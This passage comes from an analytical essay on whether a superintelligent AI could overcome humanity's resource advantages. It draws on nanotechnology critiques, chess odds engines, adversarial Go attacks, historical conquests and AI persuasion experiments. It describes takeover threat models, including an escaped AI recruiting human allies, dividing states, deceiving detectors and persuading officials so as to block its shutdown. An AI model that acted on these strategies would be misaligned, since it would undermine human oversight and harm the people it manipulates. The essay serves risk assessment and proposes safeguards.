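Luuk's work is a single-author preprint, and he describes the simulation as an illustration of his argument, not an empirical model of real AI systems. He says its strongest assumption is that intelligence never makes a test quicker. A superintelligence might find a quicker substitute for an experiment or invent a better instrument. Luuk answers that the new method would itself need testing, but he accepts that it could make later tests much faster and that the simulation ignores this. The omission could matter a great deal. If a project needed nine one-month tests and the AI spent two months on a method that cut each test to a day, it would finish in under two and a half months instead of nine.

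Each test in the model also gives only a yes or no about one hypothesis, while a well-designed experiment can reveal much more. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 samples contains a useful compound, and a test can detect the compound in a mixture. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, but testing half of them together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on takes only ten. An experiment that settled several questions at once would help even Luuk's perfect chooser. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would add little because the chooser already wastes almost no tests, but this argument seems flawed because it assumes that every discovery needs its own test.

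The researchers in the simulation run one test at a time, but a real project with a thousand laboratories could test a thousand hypotheses at once. Luuk replies that extra laboratories can't shorten a single long test or a chain of tests in which each depends on the last. More laboratories also require money and permission. Parallel testing would probably help institutions more than a hostile AI at first, because institutions own the laboratories.

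Finally, the model includes only the time spent on tests. In the case of CRISPR, the idea was missing for 25 years, and an AI that had it sooner would have saved much of that time. The formula therefore probably understates the advantage of intelligence in fields where ideas are scarce and tests are quick.

### Learning from little data

The best-known case against a strong bottleneck is a short story that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, which became the animated film *That Alien Message* (Rational Animations, 2024). Humanity in the story represents a fast-thinking AI, and the slow-witted beings who send it messages from another universe represent us. People have an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After about a month and a half, people have received 4.2 million bits, which form a single picture. The next picture arrives ten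 years later. From a handful of such pictures, scientists work out the physics of the senders' universe. Their descendants later learn to talk to the senders, read their scientific papers and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. By then, half a billion years have passed for the humans but only three days for the senders, who never suspect anything.

Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it, but he thinks people come nowhere near that limit. A yes-or-no observation can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 30 ideal observations would be enough to pick out one hypothesis from a billion. A webcam delivers far more information than that, and he claims that a superintelligence using one to watch an apple fall would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

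This reply works well against arguments that count experiments and ignore how much each one reveals, but it is weaker against the argument about time. In the story, two rival theories survive years of analysis of the first picture. The second picture counts against one of them, and the third forces a major revision of the other. People reason brilliantly and come up with the theories quickly, but they still have to wait for new data to choose between them. Even Yudkowsky's webcam AI has general relativity only as one hypothesis among several.

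The data must also be relevant to the question. One reader objected that a film of a falling rock would look the same whatever human psychology was like, so no intelligence could learn psychology from it. By the same reasoning, an AI could not work out a power grid's wiring diagram from a film of an apple.

But a real AI would start with far more than a few pictures. It could read the scientific literature and learn things from published experiments that the experimenters missed, as the humans in the story did with the senders' experiments. The history of CRISPR suggests that important discoveries can go unnoticed in existing results for decades. The need for experiments would therefore slow an AI most on questions where nobody has yet run the relevant experiment, and it would have good reason to prefer a plan that avoided those questions.

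### Fields where tests are nearly free

Research in mathematics and software rarely has to wait for physical experiments. A computer can check a formal proof, and a programmer can run new code as soon as it is written. AI has made some of its most striking recent advances in these fields. Besides the proof about fluid dynamics and the Linux vulnerabilities, Genewein and colleagues list faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Many of these came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

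These results show how far AI can go when failure has almost no consequences, because a system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. They are much weaker evidence about weapons and materials. Another item on the list is a system that ranks hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs by running tournaments between them, but researchers still have to find out whether the drugs work.

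Luuk grants that AI could acquire knowledge very quickly in purely digital fields, but adds that a theorem gives nobody physical power until someone builds something with it. An AI would not have to build anything to break into existing computers, so this bottleneck offers far less protection against hacking.

### The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed construction of objects molecule by molecule. Its best-known advocate, Eric Drexler, set out a detailed theoretical design in a 1991 thesis, with molecular-scale gears, belts and manipulators. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, an attempt to build a working machine. The collaboration proposed a factory that might fit on a desk and would use electricity and simple feedstocks, such as natural gas or propane, to make products from diamondoid, a family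 of strong, cage-like carbon structures. If such a factory could also copy itself, 30 rounds of copying would turn one factory into about a billion.

Yudkowsky has often used molecular nanotechnology to illustrate how a superintelligence could win. In his scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and gets someone to mix the proteins they send back. The proteins form simple machines, which build better ones. The last generation, which he called "diamondoid bacteria", reproduces using sunlight and air, spreads around the world and kills everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. An AI that could carry out such a plan would need no army or factories and very little human help, and institutions would have no time to coordinate. It therefore matters whether anyone could develop the technology quickly and in secret.

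The most detailed critique, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examines what happened when scientists tried to build the first parts. The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to reach large-scale molecular assembly by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its publications appear to be entirely theoretical, and only one experimental team took part.

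One of the theoretical papers shows how hard even a single step is. It describes a tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraw. Ordinary gripping doesn't work at this scale, so the tool has to form a chemical bond with the atoms and then break it. In simulations, attaching the atoms to the surface released about 3 electronvolts of energy, and pulling the tool away from them took about 5. But pulling the tool away took less energy if the atoms came with it than if they stayed behind. A tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. Two tools could also stick together and ruin each other. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation. titotal doubted this, but a reader answered that the result was possible once heat and vibration were taken into account.

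Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham gave up its experiments on diamond after ten months because the surface was extremely hard to image atom by atom, so they couldn't tell whether the atoms had landed in the right place. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. Research on building with diamondoid had largely stopped by the early 2010s. The writer titotal guesses that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all.

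Many readers thought this missed the point, because the slow progress of a small group of people is little evidence of what a superintelligence could do, and "diamondoid bacteria" was only ever one example of how it might win. One reader argued that proving a saboteur can't blow up a ship's boilers doesn't make the ship safe from him. Another replied that if the saboteur's most often cited method doesn't work, we should be at least a little less sure that he will sink the ship. That seems right, though anyone who never relied on that method should become only slightly less sure.

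A second group of replies argued that simulations taking weeks would not greatly hinder a patient AI, which might wait months or even years if nobody noticed it. It could also put almost unlimited work into theory and find better approximations. titotal thinks AI would speed up research but expects experiments to remain slow, because people have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. A fully automated laboratory could remove some of these delays, but someone would have to build it first. We can infer little about a superintelligence from the 60-year estimate, because it assumes the current pace of research, and titotal's closer look at AI covers only about a decade and leaves out an intelligence explosion.

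Yudkowsky argues that weak forces hold living cells together, that stronger machines are physically possible, and that evolution never produced them because it can only proceed by small, useful changes. A critic who simulates crystals for a living objected that strong chemical bonds form the backbone of every protein, and that only the folded shape depends partly on weaker forces. Enzymes work because they are flexible, and the critic thinks diamond's stiffness helps explain why attempts to build machines from it have failed. The two agree that diamond is stronger than protein but disagree about whether anyone could turn that strength into a working machine.

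Yudkowsky's scenario of a takeover within days would need a long series of untested machines to work almost at the first attempt, in a field where researchers could not even see whether their first step had succeeded. Given what is known now, we have little reason to expect even a superintelligence to manage that. Still, nobody has shown that molecular nanotechnology is impossible, and one small, underfunded project is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could eventually do.

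Biology is a more plausible route to the same kind of danger. Cells already copy themselves, and researchers can fold DNA into cubes, spheres and small devices, one of which targeted tumours in mice. Several readers pointed out that an AI would not need diamond if engineered bacteria could do enough harm. An AI using biology would have far less to invent, but it would still have to test its designs on living cells and wait for them to grow.

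## How far skill can make up for fewer resources

An AI would need a laboratory to test its designs on living cells, and people own the laboratories, factories, power stations and weapons. It would therefore start a conflict with far fewer resources than its opponents, and its chances would depend on how far skill could make up the difference. Nobody has measured this for wars or politics, but chess offers some evidence. A strong player can give odds, which means starting the game without one or more pieces. The best chess programs, called engines, are far stronger than any human, so games in which an engine gives a human odds test superhuman skill against extra pieces.

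### Elo ratings and an early estimate

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. A master has a rating of about 2200, a grandmaster usually 2500 or more, and the best engines about 3500. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players can each expect 0.5, and a player 400 points ahead can expect 10/11, or about 0.91.

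*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, used this scale to estimate how an engine would do with missing pieces. It gave the engine a rating of 3500 and valued a pawn at about 200 points. Players usually count a knight as three pawns, so on these figures an engine without a knight should play at about 3500 − 600 = 2900. Against a grandmaster rated 2500, its expected score would be

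E = 1 / (1 + 10^((2500 − 2900)/400)) = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91

The article put an engine without its queen at about 1500, which gives

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((2500 − 1500)/400)) ≈ 0.003

That is about one win in 300 games. The article concluded that even a superhuman intelligence could not overcome a handicap as large as a missing queen.

The first figure was far too high and the second far too low. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the engine Komodo Dragon, playing without one knight, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters, a score of 33% rather than 91%. A different engine, playing without its queen, later scored 81% against very strong players, but only in one-minute games.

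One mistake was to give each piece a fixed value in rating points, when an advantage in resources is worth more to a side that knows how to use it. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks a knight is worth about 1,000 points to an international master (the title below grandmaster) but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident anyway. If a knight is worth 1,000 points, an engine playing without one would be level with a 2500-rated grandmaster, which is much closer to Komodo Dragon's actual result.

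### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, who estimates a personal rating of about 1100, played the engine Stockfish 14 at several handicaps. In a normal game, the Elo formula would give titotal about one chance in 1.3 million. At queen odds, titotal lost only one game out of ten. With Stockfish missing two bishops, each side won about half the games. At rook odds, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to win one, and at knight odds lost every time.

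The winning method was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. On the usual count, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points of material against 30, or 30% more. If each side then loses its bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helps less because it sits in a corner during the opening, when the engine can do the most damage.

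titotal used these results against an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to go into the details of a fight that the amateur was bound to lose. The same reasoning would predict that Stockfish beats titotal without a queen, and it doesn't. titotal concluded that some imbalance in resources will always be too great for intelligence to overcome.

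That conclusion is sound, but Stockfish was a poor choice for finding out how large the imbalance must be. It searches for the best move against an opponent who replies perfectly. Once every move loses against perfect play, its search does little to favor the move most likely to confuse a human.

### Training for the handicap

Volunteers on the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero tried to build versions that could win from a losing position. Their first knight-odds bot, which started each game without one of its knights, used an ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine expect weaker replies. It won 24 games, lost 5 and drew 2 against grandmasters rated around 2500. It did worse against elite players such as David Navara, who beat it in March 2024 with six wins, two losses and two draws, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

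The team then retrained the network on knight-odds games against a program that imitated strong human players. In December 2024 the new version played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven. The two matches were short, but the handicap was the same and most of the games were equally fast, so the training probably explains most of the difference in results. The engine had learned which positions lead people to make mistakes, but it had not become better at chess in general.

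Deeper search could still make the bots worse. Kaufman, who helps run them, explained in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that after a long search the engine rates every move as hopeless, so it picks the one that would hold out longest against another engine. His team therefore limited the search to about 20,000 positions per move at knight odds and 800 at queen odds.

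Looking further ahead can make an engine play worse against humans. Suppose a trap wins if the opponent misses one reply and loses otherwise. If 60% of human opponents would miss the reply, the trap has an expected score of 0.6. An engine that assumes perfect replies values the trap at zero, so it plays a solid move that loses slowly and gives a human few chances to go wrong.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a search that avoids this problem. Leela's normal search tries many continuations and spends more time on moves that have worked well so far. Because it does this for both players, it gets closer to assuming perfect replies the longer it runs. Joshi's version stops refining the opponent's choices after a set number of tries. It then draws the opponent's replies, including mistakes, at random in the proportions it had found by then, and keeps improving its own moves. The table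 shows how often each version won at queen odds against the same fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Normal search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the normal search, the engine played worse at 20,000 positions than at 800, but with Joshi's search it kept improving as it got more computing power. The Leela bots gained about 150 rating points against humans online after switching to Joshi's search. Anyone judging from Stockfish or Leela's first attempts would have greatly underestimated how well an engine can play without its queen.

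### More time for the humans

The most striking victories came in fast games. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played 16 games against the chess engine Leela at knight odds, winning one, drawing two and losing 13. Players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura also lost a match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5.

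Human players recover much of their advantage when they have longer to think. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a former American champion rated 2473, played eight knight-odds games against Leela, with an hour for each game and 30 seconds extra per move. Blass (2025) quotes the result as two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws. After Leela lost the first two games, its team raised its search limit at the end of the first day because Benjamin had time to see further ahead than the opponent they had planned for.

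A larger test took place on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes how strong club players, masters and international masters met the bots with 90 minutes per game and 30 seconds extra per move. Leela moved at its usual fast pace and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. In 31 games without a rook it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, which is 22 points out of 31. The Elo formula, turned round, converts this into a performance rating. The human players had an average rating of 2166, so

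performance = 2166 + 400 log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 2321

In fast games against top-50 grandmasters, the same bot had a performance rating of 2909 at rook odds. Extra thinking time was therefore worth almost 600 points to the humans, though different people played in the two sets of games. The usual estimate for normal chess is about 500 points, so time may matter more when one side has extra material.

The table gives the engine's score in some of these contests. A time of 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game and two extra seconds for each move.

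| Leela's missing piece | Human side | Human's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | 3+2 | 88% |
| Knight | Benjamin | 60+30 | 44% |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters | Mostly 3+2 | 75% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average 2166 | 90+30 | 71% |

Queen odds show the same pattern. Kaufman told Blass and others that the queen-odds bot had won 338 one-minute games, drawn 50 and lost 58 against players rated over 3000 on Lichess, a chess website whose ratings run higher than official ones. This is a score of 81%, which the early estimate had ruled out. In games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, according to *From the "Mozart" of chess to many other flamingos*, the bot was only level with players rated over 2600, with 93 wins and 92 losses.

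Leela moves within a second or two in all these games, so the clock limits only the humans. In a real conflict, the nearest equivalent to the humans' thinking time is the time institutions have to work out what is happening and agree on a response. The chess results are a reason to value every extra day, but we can't convert 600 rating points into days or weeks.

### Where the handicap still wins

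Leela Chess Zero estimates that, in games with long thinking times, it is evenly matched with an international master rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook (rook odds), and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. Players well above those levels should win, but they have to play very accurately. In Jerusalem, nobody won a rook-odds game with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close, and then usually won as the opponent made further small errors.

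Leela played with a larger handicap in March 2026, giving up its queen while its opponents gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to win more than half the points in 30 consecutive fast games. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at 3+1 (three minutes per player, plus one second per move). Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, finished ahead, with 20 points to 14. Humans needed more than 70 moves on average to win a game, so even an extra second per move helped them a great deal. Kaufman, who ran the challenge, is sure that Leela's results would get worse with each added minute.

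Even a novice can beat the chess engine Leela if it starts with enough pieces missing. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, won after about nine attempts against Leela without its bishops and knights. After a few more exchanges, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger. The article also notes that online results may overstate the bot's strength, because people who start winning often stop or choose a harder handicap while those who keep losing go on playing, and because many players copy Leela's fast pace even when they have plenty of time.

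There is a limit to what skill can do in chess, but that limit moved a long way within about two years while the rules and the pieces stayed the same. We should therefore be cautious about claiming that a particular shortage of resources would stop a superintelligence, and equally cautious about assuming that skill always wins.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, a weak player can sometimes beat a superhuman program without a handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attacking programs against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The attackers learned only how to make KataGo fail, and human amateurs could beat them.

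The most effective attack got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounded that ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. The attacker won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play far above human level. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during play.

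Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against the attack in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One trained KataGo on positions from the attacks, another alternated rounds of attack and defence, and the third used a different kind of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won more than three-quarters of their games against each defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

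A superintelligence might have blind spots of this kind, and its opponents could exploit them without matching its overall ability. But they would have to find them first. The Go researchers could run KataGo as often as they liked, and it didn't change between games. A company that still held a copy of a hostile AI might be able to test it in the same way. People couldn't do this if the AI had hidden its current version or was learning during the conflict.

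Practice also explains much of Leela's success. The retrained bot learned from many games against imitations of human players, just as the Go attackers learned from games against KataGo. An AI might practise on simulated officials or generals, but a coup or a war happens only once, and the AI could not be sure its simulations were accurate until it acted. The side that can study the other more closely may do better than its general ability would suggest.

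### Moves nobody has thought of

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that chess and Go understate the weaker side's disadvantage, because both players know the complete rules. We can predict that Stockfish will beat us in a normal game without being able to predict its moves, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as Stockfish. In the real world, the weaker side may not even know which moves are possible. An Aztec soldier who saw a Spanish ship for the first time could count the men on board, but could not have guessed that they carried sticks that could kill from a distance.

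On this view, people who ask exactly how an AI would win misunderstand the problem, because any plan that people can describe, such as Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, is only an example. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst surprises in areas that people understand poorly, such as the human brain, because nobody can say what is possible there.

The argument is right that our failure to think of a winning move is weak evidence that none exists. People underestimated what the odds bots could do without a queen, even in a game whose rules they knew completely. But this doesn't show that every situation has a winning move. We can predict that titotal will usually beat Stockfish at queen odds without predicting Stockfish's moves, because we know roughly how far skill can make up for fewer resources in chess. We don't know how far it can do so for a superintelligence.

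*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence's inventions would probably look familiar, even if they worked better than ours. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess in 2017 by playing against itself, rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries and found no shortcut to victory. A superintelligence would also need energy, and any way of getting and moving it would have to obey physical laws that people already understand well.

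One reader replied that Go looks different. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful human, a chess engine wins with mostly familiar ideas, and the top Go programs play a game with far more possibilities. The real world has an even greater range of possible actions, so if the pattern continues, we should expect more surprises there. Three games are weak evidence for a trend, but the direction is plausible. Energy supplies are also one of the better-understood parts of the world, and understanding how a power station works doesn't help us much in predicting whether someone could trick its operators.

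titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. On the other hand, an AI caught early might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity, which is a far larger handicap than a queen. A reader objected that detecting a deceptive AI is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would not reveal itself until it was sure of winning. The objection is serious, but it assumes that the AI could acquire what it needed in secret. If it had to act openly to get more resources, it would have to reveal itself before it was ready.

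### Conquests by small forces

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three cases in which small groups defeated much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515, which gave the small, distant kingdom control over much of the Indian Ocean trade.

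Kokotajlo points out that these men had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly so, since the Industrial Revolution was more than two centuries away. They also knew very little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves. The governor of Cuba sent an expedition to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited most of its soldiers. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, so a takeover by an AI that started small is less far-fetched than it sounds. He does not claim that the cases prove anything about AI.

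The most obvious objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that disease helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war over the throne. None of this resulted from Spanish skill. But disease can't explain Afonso's victories, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends heavily on Afonso's case.

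Local allies weaken the analogy more. Most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital were Tlaxcalans and members of other peoples with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the city the year before, inflicting heavy losses, and he could not have returned without these allies. Pizarro also found allies among peoples who resented Inca rule, and Afonso took Goa with help from a local commander, Timoji. If we count everyone who fought on the winning side, the conquerors were much less outnumbered than in the usual story.

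Kokotajlo can reply that winning those allies was part of the conquerors' skill. A few hundred strangers understood the local rivalries well enough to get large armies to fight for them, and then kept most of the power. That is a fair point, and it makes the cases more worrying for a divided world. But we can learn little from them about coordinated institutions, because neither the Aztecs and their neighbours nor the powers around the Indian Ocean formed a lasting alliance against the invaders. Gujarat, Calicut and the Mamluk rulers of Egypt did fight the Portuguese with a combined fleet at Diu in 1509, but they lost and their alliance broke up.

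Kokotajlo also chose famous successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, who had failed to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. These failures are consistent with Kokotajlo's claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, but they make it hard to say how often a small force with similar advantages would succeed.

An AI could have a far greater advantage in skill than the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors had. But the conquerors could fight, eat and repair their equipment without their enemies' help, and ships from home brought them more soldiers and weapons. A newly escaped AI would have no home country to send reinforcements, and its opponents might own the computers it ran on. It would probably need human allies even more than Cortés did, and would have to win them over without an army to offer.

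## Persuading, deceiving and recruiting people

An AI would need human help even with routine tasks, such as unlocking a laboratory, signing for a delivery and keeping a power station running. The essay *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* argues that even hundreds of millions of highly capable AI workers, if they could only do desk jobs, would still need someone to turn their research into products. Human inaction could be just as useful to an AI. If people discovered it early, it might survive because officials disagreed about how dangerous it was.

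The AI would also have good reason to keep its opponents divided. Park and Tegmark (2023) built a game-theoretic model of conflict to explain why people threatened by AI companies fight among themselves. The model also helps explain why groups facing a common threat have often gained by uniting, and why the threat has gained by dividing them. Suppose an AI could defeat any two of five states but not three together. If it persuaded three to stay neutral, it could defeat the other two and then use everything it had captured against the rest. Each neutral state would only have to believe that it wasn't next, even if it disliked the AI. Local rivalries similarly helped Cortés gain allies.

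### What the experiments measured

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the most demanding test so far, with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three of their four studies, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table gives the change in opinion compared with that group, in points on the rating scale.

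| Human persuaders | Change they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still about four points larger.

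Speed explains most of the lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made more false claims. The AI seems to have won by making more claims than people could check, so its win is weak evidence that it understood its listeners deeply.

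In the fourth study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to fundraisers from a company that had collected for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Other experiments got people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were no better than others at producing signatures. Supplying facts, for example, was among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to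 get people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while actions increased mostly among existing supporters, who would matter more to an AI looking for helpers.

AI only recently became more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which covered older systems such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer systems with a campaign video about college fees for illegal immigrants. The video increased support by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI systems increased it by an average of 20.3.

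Most of this work tested open argument, but Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied manipulation, which they define as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason. They treat deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro covert goals in conversations about public policy, money and health with 10,101 participants in Britain, America and India. The model changed what people believed and did, but the results differed between topics and countries, and using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful. An AI therefore could not assume that a tactic that worked on one group would work on another.

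### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

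Studies with shorter follow-ups have mixed results. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made American Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of that change had faded within a week. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that were still present after about two weeks, though only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

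How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on what the AI needs a person to do. A guard only has to be persuaded long enough to open a door, but an accomplice who has to keep a secret for a year must stay convinced. Nearly all the evidence comes from single conversations, and nobody knows whether an AI that spoke to someone every day could keep the effect from fading or make it grow.

### From one person to an organisation

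All these experiments measured individuals, usually paid volunteers with little at stake. A ministry or a bank may require several signatures for an important decision. Rival advisers can point out omissions in a proposal, and officials can take a week to check its claims. The human persuaders in the experiments also had disadvantages that an official's colleagues would not have, since they were strangers to the people they spoke to and could not paste in prepared text. If AI persuades mainly by making claims faster than anyone can check them, a slow written procedure should remove much of its advantage, provided that someone checks them.

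Some simple arithmetic shows how much the rules of a decision can matter. In the study with debaters, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose an AI had the same chance with each official who opposed it, which is probably far too generous when the stakes are high, and suppose the officials decided independently. If k officials must all approve something the AI wants, its chance of success is

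P(approval) = 0.48^k

If all k must agree to act against the AI, for example by shutting it down, it only has to win over one of them:

P(blocked) = 1 − 0.52^k

| Officials who must agree | AI gets what it wants approved | AI blocks action against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 3 | 11% | 86% |
| 5 | 3% | 96% |

Requiring more signatures makes an institution harder to talk into something but easier to paralyse. The same is true of an alliance that can act only when every member agrees. One remedy is to let a single official shut an AI down but require several to switch it back on.

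Officials rarely form their views independently, because they read the same briefings and defer to the same experts. An AI might therefore do best by influencing whoever writes the briefings. It could also pose as several experts. *Is Two Better than One?* (2019) describes an older experiment in which three strong arguments persuaded people more when they came from three speakers rather than one, but the effect reversed for weak arguments. An institution can defend itself by confirming who its advisers are and whether they reached their views separately.

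Many harmful acts don't need a committee's approval. A technician with the right password can copy a file, and a laboratory manager can approve an order. An organisation may therefore be only as hard to manipulate as its least supervised member with access to something important.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Those who expect persuasion to keep improving can point out that nobody has found a limit, and that the systems that beat the debaters were far from superintelligent. Training for persuasion has also barely begun. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most, and used it to choose among at least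 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, as much as a far larger version of GPT-4o achieved. They estimated that combining the best methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

A superintelligence might practise on millions of conversations, much as the odds-playing chess bots improved by practising, and find methods that no experiment has tried.

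The opposing case starts with evidence that making models larger adds little to their persuasiveness. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested short political messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their small advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic. The *Science* study found larger returns in conversation, but these also diminished. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points, so gaining 10 points through size alone would take roughly two million times as much computing power. Tailoring the arguments to the listener added less than half a point. But two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage. Because better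 training could raise persuasion much further, the results on size are a poor guide to the limit.

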